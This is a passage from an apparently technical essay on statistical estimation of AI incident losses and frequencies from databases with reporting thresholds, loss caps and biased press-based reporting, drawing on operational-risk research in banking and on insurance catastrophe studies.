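An analyst interested only in the total may still need to correct for the threshold as well as the cap. The table shows the estimate each partial correction would give in a very large sample.

| Fit | Median | σ | 99% quantile | Mean | Incidents a year | Annual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $219,000 | 0.96 | $2.1 million | $348,000 | 100 | $34.8 million |
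| Cap corrected, threshold ignored | $235,000 | 1.09 | $3.0 million | $425,000 | 100 | $42.5 million |
| Threshold corrected, capped losses taken as exactly $1 million | $135,000 | 1.28 | $2.7 million | $307,000 | 128 | $39.3 million |
| Both corrected | $50,000 | 2.00 | $5.2 million | $369,000 | 200 | $73.9 million |

Either correction alone recovers only a small part of the missing total. The threshold leaves out small losses and the cap understates large ones, so both make losses look less spread out than they are. If only one is corrected, σ is still far too low, and the fitted curve has too few very large and very small losses.

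Treating capped losses as exact, as in the third row, also lowers the estimated number of missing incidents from 200 to 128, because that estimate depends on σ. Moscadelli and colleagues point out that censoring affects the severity estimate but not the frequency, which is true when losses are capped but there is no reporting threshold. When the data have both, an analyst who cares only about frequency still has to handle the cap properly.

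Leaving small incidents out of the total matters much less than leaving the threshold out of the fit. If the fit allows for the threshold, dropping every incident below $50,000 removes only $1.7 million from the total. If it doesn't, the curve is wrong for large losses too. This is why ignoring the threshold in the second row changes the estimate by over $30 million, and why that result doesn't contradict Mignola and Ugoccioni. Chernobai, Menn and colleagues describe a safe way for banks to leave out small losses. They fit the truncated distribution, keep the recorded frequency, and simulate only losses above the threshold. For high quantiles of the annual loss, this gives practically the same answer as the full correction.

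### How few missing incidents it takes

A database that misses only a few incidents can still produce a poor fit. The next table uses the same true distribution without a cap and shows how far off a naive fit would be as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Share of incidents missing | Naive σ (true value 2) | Error in 99% quantile of one loss | Error in annual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $480 | 1% | 1.94 | −9% | −8% |
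| $1,900 | 5% | 1.80 | −22% | −19% |
| $3,900 | 10% | 1.69 | −29% | −25% |
| $9,300 | 20% | 1.53 | −33% | −30% |
| $50,000 | 50% | 1.21 | −22% | −31% |
| $143,000 | 70% | 1.03 | +6% | −30% |

A threshold of only $1,900 makes the estimated total 19% too low, even though the missing incidents cost almost nothing. On the log scale, a loss of $500 is as far below the median as a loss of $5 million is above it. Removing the smallest losses therefore lowers σ a great deal, which also shortens the upper tail of the fitted lognormal. Adding up the uncapped records would avoid this error and give almost exactly the right total.

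The error in the total barely changes once the threshold passes $9,300, because the naive mean rises almost as fast as the naive count falls when more incidents go unreported. At the highest threshold, the rise in the median pushes the naive 99% quantile above the true one.

### Bank and catastrophe losses

Most research on this problem comes from banking, because international rules once let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational losses. The capital had to cover a year's total losses in 999 years out of 1,000. *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk* (Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly, 2007) calculates how the required capital depends on the treatment of the reporting threshold. Its naive model is the naive fit, and its truncated model corrects both severity and frequency, as above. Its shifted model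 subtracts the threshold from each loss and fits a lognormal to the remainder, as if no losses fell below the threshold.

They assumed lognormal losses arriving at random, with σ equal to 1 or 2, up to 70% of losses missing, and between one recorded loss a century and a million a year. For each combination, they worked out the parameters the naive and shifted models would have if fitted to unlimited data, and compared the resulting 99.9% quantile of the annual loss with the true one.

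The naive model gave too low a figure in every practical case. With σ = 1, the shortfall grew with the share of losses missing, to about 35%. With σ = 2 and at least ten recorded losses a year, it exceeded 50%. Luo and colleagues also proved that the naive σ is too low at any threshold. For single losses, they found that the naive model understates the 99% quantile when fewer than 66% of losses are missing, which agrees with the change of sign in the table above. They add that fitting any distribution is impractical when more than 60% of losses are missing, and a public AI incident database could easily be missing more than that.

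In the study, the shifted model usually gave too high a figure. The bias appeared abruptly and was already significant with 1% to 5% of losses missing. With σ = 1, one recorded loss a year and more than 10% of losses missing, the figure was about double the true one. With σ = 2, it was almost always within 10% of the true one. The model also does well in our example if we leave out the cap, estimating an annual total of about $75.6 million against a true $73.9 million.

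Whether the shifted model is wrong depends on what happens below the threshold. *Treatment of the data collection threshold in operational risk*, by Cavallo, Rosenthal and colleagues, objects that calling the model biased assumes the true distribution is truncated. Goodness-of-fit tests may not settle the matter, since *Model Uncertainty in Operational Risk Modeling Due to Data Truncation* found that shifted and truncated versions of one heavy-tailed distribution both fitted the legal losses very well. But AI incidents costing less than $50,000 do happen, and the shifted model leaves them out. In our example it gives a median loss of about $187,000 and a count of 100 incidents, so it is no use for estimating the typical loss or the frequency. It could still be useful to an insurer whose policies pay only for losses above the threshold.

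Two related studies measured the naive error in less extreme years. Chernobai, Menn and colleagues looked at the annual loss that a bank exceeds in one year out of 100. The naive estimate was 11% to 36% too low with 5% of losses missing, and 20% to 57% too low with 10% missing. The errors were largest where the losses were most spread out. Moscadelli and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of μ and σ, with 4% to 49% of losses missing. The naive fit understated the expected annual loss by 35% on average and by about 60% at worst. It understated the loss exceeded in one year out of 20 by 50% on average and by about 80% at worst. According to the same paper, practitioners used the naive approach most often.

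These calculations all use invented parameters. *Modelling catastrophe claims with left-truncated severity distributions* (Chernobai, Burnecki and colleagues, 2005) made the comparison with real data, the insured losses from US natural catastrophes between 1990 and 1996. The data include only catastrophes costing more than $25 million.

| | Naive lognormal | Corrected lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 1.12 | 1.76 |
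| Median loss | $116 million | $35 million |
| Mean loss | $217 million | $164 million |
| Estimated share below $25 million | 8.6% | 42.8% |
| Chance of ruin within five years | 0.5% | 10.4% |

The median and mean losses follow from the published parameters. The corrected mean is lower, but the corrected frequency is 75% higher than the recorded one, so the expected annual total rises by about a third. Goodness-of-fit tests firmly rejected the naive lognormal but not the corrected one, so in this case the problem with the naive fit was detectable from the data alone.

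The last row is for a hypothetical insurer with $10 billion of capital that charges 30% more than its expected claims. Ruin means that claims use up the capital and all the premiums collected so far. The correction makes ruin 19 times as likely, even though the corrected model also assumes higher premiums. With a heavier-tailed distribution, the correction only doubles the chance of ruin, from 7.9% to 16.0%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed shape. For some shapes, a naive fit overstates the severe losses.

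None of these studies includes a cap. For AI incident data with both a reporting threshold and capped losses, the naive estimate could fall further short, as it does in the invented example.

### Allowing for uncertain parameters

All the fits so far assume unlimited data. Luo and colleagues also tried the three models on a small sample, which is closer to what an analyst of AI losses would have. They simulated four years of losses with μ = 3, σ = 2 and an average of 20 losses a year, then removed those below the 10% quantile, which left 62 records.

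They estimated the 99.9% annual loss in two ways. The usual way treats the fitted parameters as if they were the true ones. The other allows for the many different values of μ, σ and λ that could have produced the 62 records. For this, they drew a set of values from the range that the data support, simulated one year of losses, and repeated this a million times with new values each time. The 99.9% quantile of the simulated annual losses then reflects both random variation in losses and uncertainty about the parameters.

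| Model | Fitted σ | Standard error of σ | 99.9% annual loss, parameters fixed | 99.9% annual loss, parameters uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.51 | 0.14 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| Shifted | 1.86 | 0.17 | 22,000 | 32,000 |
| Truncated | 1.84 | 0.23 | 18,000 | 51,000 |

Allowing for uncertainty raises all three estimates, because high values of σ raise the tail more than low values reduce it. The truncated estimate nearly triples, while the others rise by less than half. The truncated model has larger standard errors because the missing part of the curve has to be inferred from the observed part. The other two models treat the data as complete, so they understate the uncertainty. The shifted estimate seems cautious with fixed parameters because it is higher than the truncated one, but it is well below the truncated one once uncertainty is included. Luo and colleagues report that this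 pattern was typical of their other test cases.

The parameters used in the simulation imply a true 99.9% annual loss of roughly 50,000. The final truncated estimate is very close to that, partly by luck. With fixed parameters, the truncated model gave only 18,000, mainly because the σ estimated from this sample was 1.84 instead of the true value of 2. Correcting for the threshold roughly doubled the naive estimate, but sampling error still left the result at little more than a third of the true loss. With a few dozen AI losses, an analyst who makes both corrections and then reports a single figure for the 99.9% annual loss could be just as far off.

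## What the fit assumes below the threshold and above the cap

A corrected fit uses exact losses only between the threshold and the cap. Outside that range it extends the fitted curve, so the estimates there depend on which type of curve the analyst chose and how precisely the records determine its parameters.

### Many curves fit the same records

This example uses the same invented database as before, with a true median loss of $50,000, a σ of 2, a threshold of $50,000 and a cap of $1 million. We assume that its 100 records match the proportions the true distribution predicts. For each σ in the table, we find the median that best fits those records and calculate what the resulting curve implies.

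| σ | Best-fitting median | Share of incidents missing | Incidents a year | Annual total | Records less probable than under σ = 2 by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $118,000 | 28% | 140 | $51 million | 2.3 |
| 2 | $50,000 | 50% | 200 | $74 million | 1 |
| 2.5 | $15,100 | 68% | 317 | $109 million | 1.3 |
| 3 | $3,300 | 82% | 549 | $163 million | 1.9 |
| 5 | $0.34 | 99.1% | 11,500 | $1.05 billion | 5.0 |

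A conventional 95% range keeps every value of σ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak, which means the records are at most 6.8 times less probable under that value than under the best fit. All five rows of the table fall within this range. The estimated number of incidents therefore runs from about 130 to more than 11,500, when the true number is 200. The 100 records are even consistent with half of all AI incidents costing less than 34 cents, which nobody would believe.

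The five curves are hard to tell apart because they nearly coincide between $50,000 and $1 million. They predict that between 11 and 17 of every 100 records will be capped, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A higher σ spreads the losses out and a lower median shifts them down, and the two changes almost cancel in the part of the curve we can see.

With 75 records or fewer in the same proportions, the 95% range has no upper bound. It then includes the Pareto limit, where the estimated number of missing incidents is infinite. A search can still return a plausible σ of 2, so an analyst would notice the problem only by also checking how flat the likelihood is around that estimate.

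In *Estimating operational risk capital*, Opdyke and Cavallo studied the same problem in bank losses by deriving influence functions, which measure how far one additional loss moves an estimate. They found that truncation strengthens the correlation between a distribution's parameters, and that maximum likelihood estimates then sometimes respond to new losses in counterintuitive ways.

Our example shows one such response if we remove the cap and add a single loss of just over $50,000 to 100 records that match the true distribution. The best-fitting σ rises from 2 to 2.06, and the estimated number of incidents rises from 200 to about 218. The loss that one incident in 25,000 exceeds rises by about 6%. The added small loss lengthens the fitted tail because a record near the threshold makes the fit estimate many more incidents below it.

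### Extreme estimates are too high on average

A naive fit usually understates extreme losses, however many records it uses. A correct fit does not have this error in very large samples, but in small samples it overstates extreme losses on average.

The cause is Jensen's inequality, which applies because a quantile, exp(μ + σz), rises faster and faster as σ increases. If a bank has 25 losses a year, the annual total it exceeds in one year out of 1,000 is roughly the size that one loss in 25,000 exceeds, for which z is 3.94. Suppose the true σ is 2 and a small sample is equally likely to give 1.5 or 2.5, with the median correct. The low estimate gives 14% of the true quantile and the high one 719%, so the average estimate is 3.7 times the true quantile even though the average σ is right.

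Opdyke (2014), in *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness*, measured the effect by simulation. For each of 36 severity distributions, he generated 1,000 samples of ten years of losses, fitted the correct type of distribution to each sample by maximum likelihood, and compared the average estimate of the 99.9% annual loss with the true value. The samples held about 150 to 1,000 losses, and the truncated distributions had a threshold of $10,000. The table gives the average overstatement for four of his lognormals and the share of losses below each threshold, calculated from the parameters.

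| μ, σ | Share below threshold | About 150 losses | About 250 | About 500 | About 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.75, 2.7 | No threshold | 14% | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| 10.2, 1.95 | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| 9, 2.2 | 54% | 52% | 27% | 14% | 5% |
| 10, 2.8 | 39% | 91% | 40% | 17% | 9% |

The first and last rows are comparable because their true 99.9% annual losses are both close to $2 billion at 25 losses a year. With about 250 losses, the threshold triples the bias. It also raises the typical error of a single estimate (the root mean square error) from $1.2 billion to $3.0 billion, which is more than the true loss.

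Opdyke points out that the median estimate should be about right even though the average overstatement is 40%, because a few enormous overestimates pull up the average. Roughly half of all samples still give too low a figure, so dividing every estimate by 1.4 would make the low ones even lower.

Opdyke's own remedy scales each estimate down by an amount that depends on how sharply the quantile curves upward as the parameters vary around their fitted values. For the last row of the table, with 250 losses, this brings the average estimate to within 1% of the true value of $1.96 billion, but the typical error is still $1.7 billion. Opdyke also urges caution with samples smaller than the ones he tested, and a dataset of a few dozen AI losses would be much smaller.

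All of these results assume that the analyst knows the right type of distribution. Larsen (2015), in *Operational Risk Models and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Error for Small Sample-Sizes*, made the same assumption and compared several types. For the lognormal, the textbook formulas described the uncertainty in the parameters well even in small samples, but errors in the extreme quantile generally did not follow a normal distribution. An analyst should therefore not put a symmetrical margin around a tail estimate. It is better to draw many samples from the fitted distribution, refit the distribution to each one and look at the spread of the results, as Larsen did. He also found that distributions differ greatly in how many losses they need for a stable estimate, and that the most flexible one he tried gave very unstable quantiles.

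### Lognormal and Pareto tails

The shape of the curve above the cap matters even if the fit below it is perfect. The usual alternative to a lognormal tail is a Pareto tail, whose tail index α sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 1.2, 6.3% of losses above $1 million also exceed $10 million, 6.3% of those exceed $100 million, and the same ratio holds for every further tenfold increase. *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* (de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, 2007) describes this as scale invariance, meaning that the data look the same in hundreds of dollars as in millions.

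Under a lognormal, the share of incidents above one loss level that also exceed the next keeps falling as losses grow. The table starts from 1,000 incidents above the $1 million cap and compares the lognormal in our example with a Pareto tail.

| Tail above $1 million | Above $10 million | Above $100 million | Above $1 billion | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, median $50,000, σ = 2 | 60 | 1.1 | 0.006 | $3.8 million |
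| Pareto, index 1.2 | 63 | 4.0 | 0.25 | $6.0 million |

The two tails are almost identical up to $10 million, so we might not be able to tell them apart even with exact amounts for several hundred of these incidents, and capped records give us no amounts. But in the example, which has 13.4 capped incidents a year, replacing the lognormal tail with the Pareto tail raises the annual total from $74 million to $103 million.

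The average loss above a cap u is uα/(α − 1), which rises steeply as α approaches 1. With a $1 million cap, it is $11 million when α is 1.1 and $21 million when α is 1.05. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Any set of incidents has a finite average, but that average does not converge as incidents are added, because a new loss eventually exceeds all the earlier ones combined.

Fits to bank losses often imply an infinite expected loss. De Fontnouvelle and his co-authors examined losses above €10,000 at six large banks in 2001. On logarithmic scales, the share of losses above each amount often fell in a nearly straight line, as it would for a Pareto, and many of the slopes were shallow enough to imply an infinite mean. They argue that the true tails are lighter, partly because standard estimation methods make tails look too heavy in small samples. They also could not formally reject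 a lognormal.

That failure to reject is weak evidence for the lognormal. Hadley and colleagues simulated losses from a distribution with a tail index of 0.84, so its mean was infinite. Each data set covered 10 to 14 years at about 100 losses a year, with only the smallest 2.5% missing. A standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject the lognormal in 39 of 50 cases. One reason is that a lognormal can resemble a heavier tail if the fit is allowed to place a large share of losses below the threshold. The test would have even less power on an AI data set with fewer records and far more missing incidents.

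### Three fits to the indemnity losses

The 1,500 US indemnity losses show how much the answers can differ. Poudyal and colleagues fitted a lognormal and two composite models to the version with a $500 deductible and a $100,000 limit. A composite model uses a lognormal for ordinary losses and a Pareto-type curve above a splicing point, where the two curves must have the same height and slope. In the first composite, this leaves the splicing point, the lognormal's σ and the tail index to estimate. The second uses a generalised Pareto, which has one more parameter.

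In the table, AIC is a score that combines how well a model fits with a penalty for each parameter, and a lower score is better. The mean losses and the last column can be calculated from the published parameters.

| Model | AIC | Tail index | Average payment | Mean loss | Expected number of losses above $2.17 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 28,916.6 | – | $26,750 | $44,000 | 0.9 |
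| Lognormal-Pareto | 28,914.4 | 0.885 | $26,610 | Infinite | 10 |
| Lognormal-generalised Pareto | 28,916.4 | 1.020 | $26,630 | About $600,000 | 7 |

A difference of about two points in AIC indicates a slight preference at most. The average payment is nearly the same under each model, but the mean loss is $44,000, about $600,000 or infinite, depending on the model. Poudyal and colleagues conclude that the simpler lognormal is good enough for data like these, because the limit has removed the large losses that a composite model is designed to describe. Their conclusion is reasonable for pricing cover up to $100,000, but it doesn't justify trusting the lognormal above the limit.

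We can check the predictions above the cap here because the researchers imposed it themselves and the original file still has the amounts. The largest loss in that file is $2,173,595. The lognormal predicts about one loss of at least that size, and the composites predict ten and seven. Unless policy limits had already reduced several of the original amounts, the lognormal was much closer, although AIC slightly favoured both composites. An AI incident database with a real cap doesn't contain the uncapped amounts, so the same check isn't possible.

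### Are AI losses heavy-tailed?

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues on theoretical grounds that large losses follow a Pareto-like distribution. Perrier models an AI system with a control parameter that fluctuates at random, such as the computing power behind the system or the intensity of attacks on it. While the parameter is below a critical value, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Once the parameter passes that value, the safe state disappears, the system jumps to a harmful one, and the loss grows as a power of the distance past the critical value.

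The conclusion depends on an assumption about the control parameter. In Perrier's main example, the harmful state grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value. If the loss is the square of that state, it is proportional to the distance, so its tail is only as heavy as the control parameter's. If the parameter rarely goes far past the critical value, the loss would have a thin tail. The loss has a Pareto tail if the parameter has one, or if the harm grows without limit near the critical value, which doesn't happen in the square-root example. Perrier acknowledges that several kinds of tail are possible.

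The paper fits no loss data and refers to a "dearth of empirical data on AI risk". It describes one way heavy tails could arise, but an analyst can't use it to determine whether the tail index is 0.9, 1.2 or 3. A more ordinary mechanism seems at least as plausible to me as a jump between states. If one model serves thousands of companies, a single fault can cause thousands of losses at once. Estimating the index from that mechanism would also require data, in this case on how many customers each fault reaches.

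### What an analyst can report instead

The safest option is to count each loss only up to the cap. The five curves in the first table give annual totals from $51 million to $1.05 billion, but if every loss above $1 million counts as exactly $1 million, the totals range only from $35 million to $39 million. An insurer whose policies stop at $1 million needs only the capped total. A government that wants to know the full cost of AI failures needs the uncapped total, and the analyst can at least report the number of incidents above the cap separately, without estimating their losses.

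A likelihood profile for the number of incidents is better than a single estimate because it shows the range of plausible counts, including when that range has no upper limit. It extends the calculation behind the first table until the records become too improbable. The profile compares only curves of one type, so a narrow range for a lognormal does not rule out a large error from choosing the lognormal.

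Fitting several types of distribution partly addresses that problem. In the indemnity example, an analyst who saw all three means would not publish any of them as a firm result. Comparing fits also helps below the threshold. Cavallo and colleagues judged truncated and shifted lognormals "equally valid or invalid" for bank losses with a collection threshold, yet in our example the truncated model implies 200 incidents and the shifted model implies 100. However, the spread of the fits is not a confidence interval, and the true answer may lie outside it.

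Chen and Cosslett (2021), in *Semi-Nonparametric Estimation of Operational Risk Capital with Extreme Loss Events*, prefer one flexible curve to several rigid ones. They cite a study in which removing the three largest losses cut the estimated 99.9% quantile by 65%. They think such losses are genuine and that the instability comes from fitting a simple curve to a mixture of different kinds of event. Their model adds parameters to a standard distribution until the tail fits. On one bank's data, it gave capital estimates of the same order as the total recorded losses, a result they call intuitive. A believable estimate is reassuring but isn't evidence that the tail is right. The method also needs exact amounts for the largest losses, which capped records don't have.

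Outside information can narrow the range far more than a better curve can. In simulations with a truncated lognormal, Zhou and colleagues found that a Bayesian method gave much more reliable estimates in small samples than maximum likelihood, even with a standard prior that contains no information about the losses. A prior that does contain such information has a stronger effect. Suppose data on ordinary software failures suggest a σ of 2, give or take 0.3. Adding this to the 100 records in our example narrows the range for the number of incidents from 130 to more than 11,500 down to roughly 140 to 330. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the prior, so the narrower range is reliable only if losses from AI incidents vary about as much as those from ordinary software failures.

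The banking literature has a formal version of this. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (2009) combines a bank's own losses with industry data and expert opinion. Its lognormal model uses all three to estimate the log-mean but treats the log-standard deviation as known. This keeps the mathematics simple, but the log-standard deviation is the parameter that matters most here.

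Finally, an analyst can set a bound on the largest possible loss, which makes every mean finite. Suppose losses above $1 million follow a Pareto with the index of 0.885 from the indemnity fit, and any loss that would exceed the bound is counted as equal to it. The average loss above the cap is then $7 million with a bound of $100 million, $17 million with a bound of $10 billion, and $35 million with a bound of $1 trillion, so the choice of bound largely determines the answer. The choice matters less with an index of 1.2, where the average is $4.0 million with a bound of $100 million and $6.0 million with no bound. An analyst can defend a bound based on a policy limit or the value of a building, but it is much less clear how to choose one for a fault in a model that thousands of companies use.

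## Reporting thresholds that are unknown, gradual or moving

A database built on news stories has no single known reporting threshold comparable to an insurance deductible. Whether an incident is included depends partly on the size of the loss, but also on how novel the failure was, who suffered from it and which company was involved. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says something shocking to an American customer, which may go viral within hours. They contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country, which nobody may ever report. Allmendinger and colleagues found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any company in their sample of US-listed firms except Alphabet, and they warn that databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

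### The general model

Let r(x) be the reporting probability for a loss of size x. The density of the recorded losses is then the true density times the reporting probability, rescaled so that it adds up to one:

recorded density = f(x) · r(x) / P, where P = ∫ f(x) · r(x) dx.

P is the share of all incidents that enter the database, so n records imply n/P incidents. The fixed threshold used so far is the special case where r(x) is 0 below d and 1 above it.

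The recorded losses show only the product of f and r. If r(x) were half as large at every size, the recorded losses would look the same, but they would represent twice as many incidents. The overall level of reporting therefore can't be estimated from loss amounts alone. The fixed-threshold model avoids this problem by assuming that every loss above d is recorded, which is hard to believe of a database that relies on journalists.

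r(x) averages over all incidents of the same size, so it includes the effects of novelty, victim and company. If novelty is unrelated to loss size, it affects only P. But large companies probably have both larger losses and more press coverage, which makes r(x) rise more steeply.

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record the incident and disclose it. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge it in scope. If 70% of the incidents that reach each stage pass it, only 12% enter the database. Small effects of loss size also compound across the stages. If a loss ten times as large is 10% more likely to pass each stage, it is 77% more likely to enter the database.

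### When reporting grows as a power of the loss

That last example is close to a power law, r(x) = c·x^b with b = 0.25, under which a tenfold larger loss is 1.78 times as likely to be reported. For a lognormal, we can work out the effect exactly. With y = ln x, the normal density is proportional to exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)), and the reporting probability is proportional to exp(by). Multiplying them and completing the square gives something proportional to

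exp(−(y − μ − bσ²)²/(2σ²)).

This is again a normal density with the same σ, but its mean is μ + bσ². The recorded losses are exactly lognormal, so no test of fit can detect the bias, however many records there are. With b = 0.25 and σ = 2, the log-mean is too high by 1, so the apparent mean, median and every other quantile are 2.7 times their true values. With the same b and σ = 2.5, the factor is 4.8.

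Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because the records above it still follow the shifted lognormal. In the earlier example, with a median loss of $50,000 and σ = 2, suppose the reporting probability rises as the 0.25 power of the loss until it reaches one at $100 million. It is then 15% for a $50,000 loss and 32% for a $1 million loss. An analyst who drops every record below $50,000 and correctly fits a left-truncated lognormal to the rest will get a median of $136,000 instead of the true $50,000. For every 100 records kept, the fit implies 145 incidents, while the true number is about 850.

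The reporting probability r(x) can't exceed one, so its power law has to stop at some loss. In this example it stops at $100 million, which hardly matters because only about one incident in 14,000 costs more than that. If the probability reached one at $1 million instead, 13% of the records would be above that amount, while the shifted lognormal predicts 16%. An analyst with 100 records couldn't detect that difference. In a database with duplicates, r(x) is the average number of entries per incident and can exceed one. The OECD monitor groups related news stories only within a four-day window, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that later coverage can split one incident into several entries. The largest incidents presumably get the longest coverage, so duplicates would push the recorded losses upwards, as a rising reporting probability does.

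### When each incident has its own threshold

A different model gives each incident a threshold of its own, which depends on everything about the incident except its size. A failure that makes a good story might need a loss of only $1,000 to be reported, and a dull accounting error might need $2 million. Suppose the logarithms of these thresholds are normally distributed with mean τ and standard deviation ω, independently of the losses. The reporting probability is then Φ((ln x − τ)/ω), and the recorded log-losses have the density

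g(y) = φ((y − μ)/σ) · Φ((y − τ)/ω) / (σP), with P = Φ((μ − τ)/√(σ² + ω²)).

The formula for P follows because an incident is recorded when its log-loss exceeds its log-threshold, and the difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. The recorded log-losses then follow an extended skew-normal distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a thinner left tail.

The table uses the same true distribution, with typical thresholds centred on $50,000, so in every row half of all incidents are recorded. The naive fit is an ordinary lognormal fit to the records. The last column gives the number of records at which the skewness of the log-losses would be twice its sampling error, which is roughly when the skewness becomes noticeable.

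| Spread of thresholds, ω | Naive median | Naive σ | Error in 99% quantile | Skewness | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed threshold) | $247,000 | 1.21 | −22% | 1.00 | 25 |
| 1 | $208,000 | 1.40 | +3% | 0.45 | 120 |
| 2 | $155,000 | 1.65 | +37% | 0.14 | 1,300 |
| 4 | $102,000 | 1.87 | +50% | 0.02 | 42,000 |

The naive fit understates extreme losses when the reporting threshold is sharp. When the threshold is gradual, the fit overstates them, because even fairly large losses are often missing from the data. An analyst who doesn't know how gradual the threshold is therefore can't tell whether the fitted tail is too light or too heavy.

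Skewness identifies the model. If true log-losses are symmetrical, any skewness in the recorded ones must come from reporting, and its size and form indicate τ and ω. With ω = 2, 95% of thresholds lie between about $1,000 and $2.5 million, which doesn't seem too wide for press coverage. But detecting the skewness would take about 1,300 incidents with dollar amounts, and estimating four parameters from it would take far more. The method also fails if true log-losses are themselves skewed, because the estimates of τ and ω would then reflect skewness that reporting didn't cause.

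### Publicly reported bank losses

The nearest precedent for AI incident data comes from banking. In the early 2000s, two vendors, OpRisk Analytics and OpVantage, compiled operational losses above $1 million from news reports, court filings and securities filings. AI incident records come from much the same sources, but the bank losses had dollar amounts. The median recorded US loss was $6 million in both databases, and the 95th percentile was $88 million in one and $93 million in the other.

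A team at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003), in *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, gave each loss a random threshold, as above. They assumed that true losses above $1 million follow a Pareto distribution. They first tried normally distributed log-thresholds, but the fit often failed to converge, so they switched to the logistic distribution, a similar bell shape with fatter tails. The reporting probability is then

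r(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln x − τ))).

For losses well below the typical threshold, this is practically a power law with exponent β, so the bias described earlier arises here too.

The two databases gave almost the same Pareto index, about 1.5. An $86 million loss had a 50% chance of being reported. In the fitted distribution, the 99th percentile of losses above $1 million is roughly $20 million. In the raw data it is more than $300 million, so ignoring the reporting bias would overstate it about 15-fold.

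The paper also puts the chance that a loss becomes public at 80% for a $500 million loss and 10% for a $5 million loss. With the fitted Pareto, these figures would put the 95% quantile of recorded losses at about $26 million, but the quantile in the data was around $90 million. Perhaps the software divided by β where the printed formula multiplies by it. Dividing gives a quantile of about $85 million and changes the two chances to about 90% and 3%. The share of losses above $1 million that became public would then be about 1.4% instead of 5%.

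The reporting curve was also much less stable than the tail. When de Fontnouvelle and colleagues replaced the Pareto with a slightly more flexible distribution, the OpVantage tail estimate hardly changed, but the loss size with a 50% chance of being reported rose from $86 million to about $340 million.

Recorded losses clearly differed between business lines such as retail banking and trading. The study tested two explanations, one in which only reporting differed between lines and one in which only the true losses differed, and could reject neither. An analyst who finds that recorded losses from coding agents are larger than those from chatbots would also have difficulty telling whether the true losses or only the reporting differs, probably with far fewer records.

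To estimate loss frequency, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues asked banks instead of using the public databases. The banks told them that a large international bank typically has 50 to 80 losses above $1 million a year. For most kinds of AI system, there is no such group of companies with internal records to ask.

### Thresholds that change over time

Shevchenko and Temnov (2009), in *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold*, deal with a threshold that moves by known amounts. This happens when a bank changes its reporting policy, or when an analyst adjusts old losses for inflation and has to adjust the old threshold as well. Each loss contributes to the likelihood with the threshold that applied at the time, as in the fit with several sources. The new part is the frequency. If incidents arrive at a constant rate λ and the threshold in year m is L_m, the estimate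 is

λ = total records / Σ over years of (1 − F(L_m)).

Suppose 200 incidents happen every year, their losses have the usual median of $50,000 and σ of 2, and growing press interest lowers the reporting threshold from $200,000 to $50,000.

| Year | Threshold | Share of incidents above it | Records | Median recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | 24% | 49 | $514,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | 36% | 73 | $307,000 |
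| 3 | $50,000 | 50% | 100 | $193,000 |

Someone who looked only at the records would conclude that incidents had doubled and become milder. When the thresholds are known, the formula gives the correct rate, 222/1.11 = 200 a year. Shevchenko and Temnov tested their method only on simulated data, but the formula straightforwardly extends the one for a fixed threshold.

They also point out that if the threshold changes in an unknown way while the true frequency changes too, the two changes may be hard to tell apart. This is the normal case for AI incident databases, but they leave it aside and doubt that it matters in practice.

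Recorded loss amounts can sometimes distinguish a falling threshold from a real increase in incidents. In the table, the median recorded loss falls with the threshold, whereas a real doubling of incidents would leave it at $514,000. But if press attention doubled every incident's probability of being reported, regardless of size, the number of records would double and the median recorded loss would stay the same, just as if incidents had doubled. A general fall in thresholds has the same effect if the probability of reporting follows a power law in loss size, because it multiplies every reporting probability by the same constant.

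The self-harm case study by Mengesha and colleagues suggests how fast reporting can change. They estimated from usage figures that harmful US chatbot conversations of this kind rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, a factor of 1.7. Over the same period, matching entries rose from two to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from eight to 77 in the OECD monitor. The estimates are rough, and removing duplicates and composite stories from the OECD entries left only one case for 2024 and three for 2025. Still, a sixfold or tenfold rise in entries is not good evidence that harm rose by as much.

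Reporting can also change for reasons unrelated to the press. Of the 5,866 submissions that the AI Incident Database had received by 2026, 84% came from 123 named contributors, so submissions could drop if a few of them stopped contributing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, gets its largest block of records from a single independent research site and states that none of its counts estimates how often incidents occur.

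Reporting delays cause databases to undercount recent incidents. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an autonomous-vehicle incident and its report, but a median delay of only one day for deepfake incidents since 2021. If delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 170 days, a database consulted on December 31 contains only 59% of the year's incidents that will eventually enter it. The reporting probability must then be multiplied by the probability that the delay is shorter than the time since the incident. Abraham and colleagues make this kind of correction, called nowcasting, before they look for trends. Severity estimates would also depend on whether costly incidents take longer to appear, which seems likely when the amount becomes public only through a lawsuit. Leaving out the latest year or two is cruder but avoids most of the problem.

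### Estimating under-reporting from overlap

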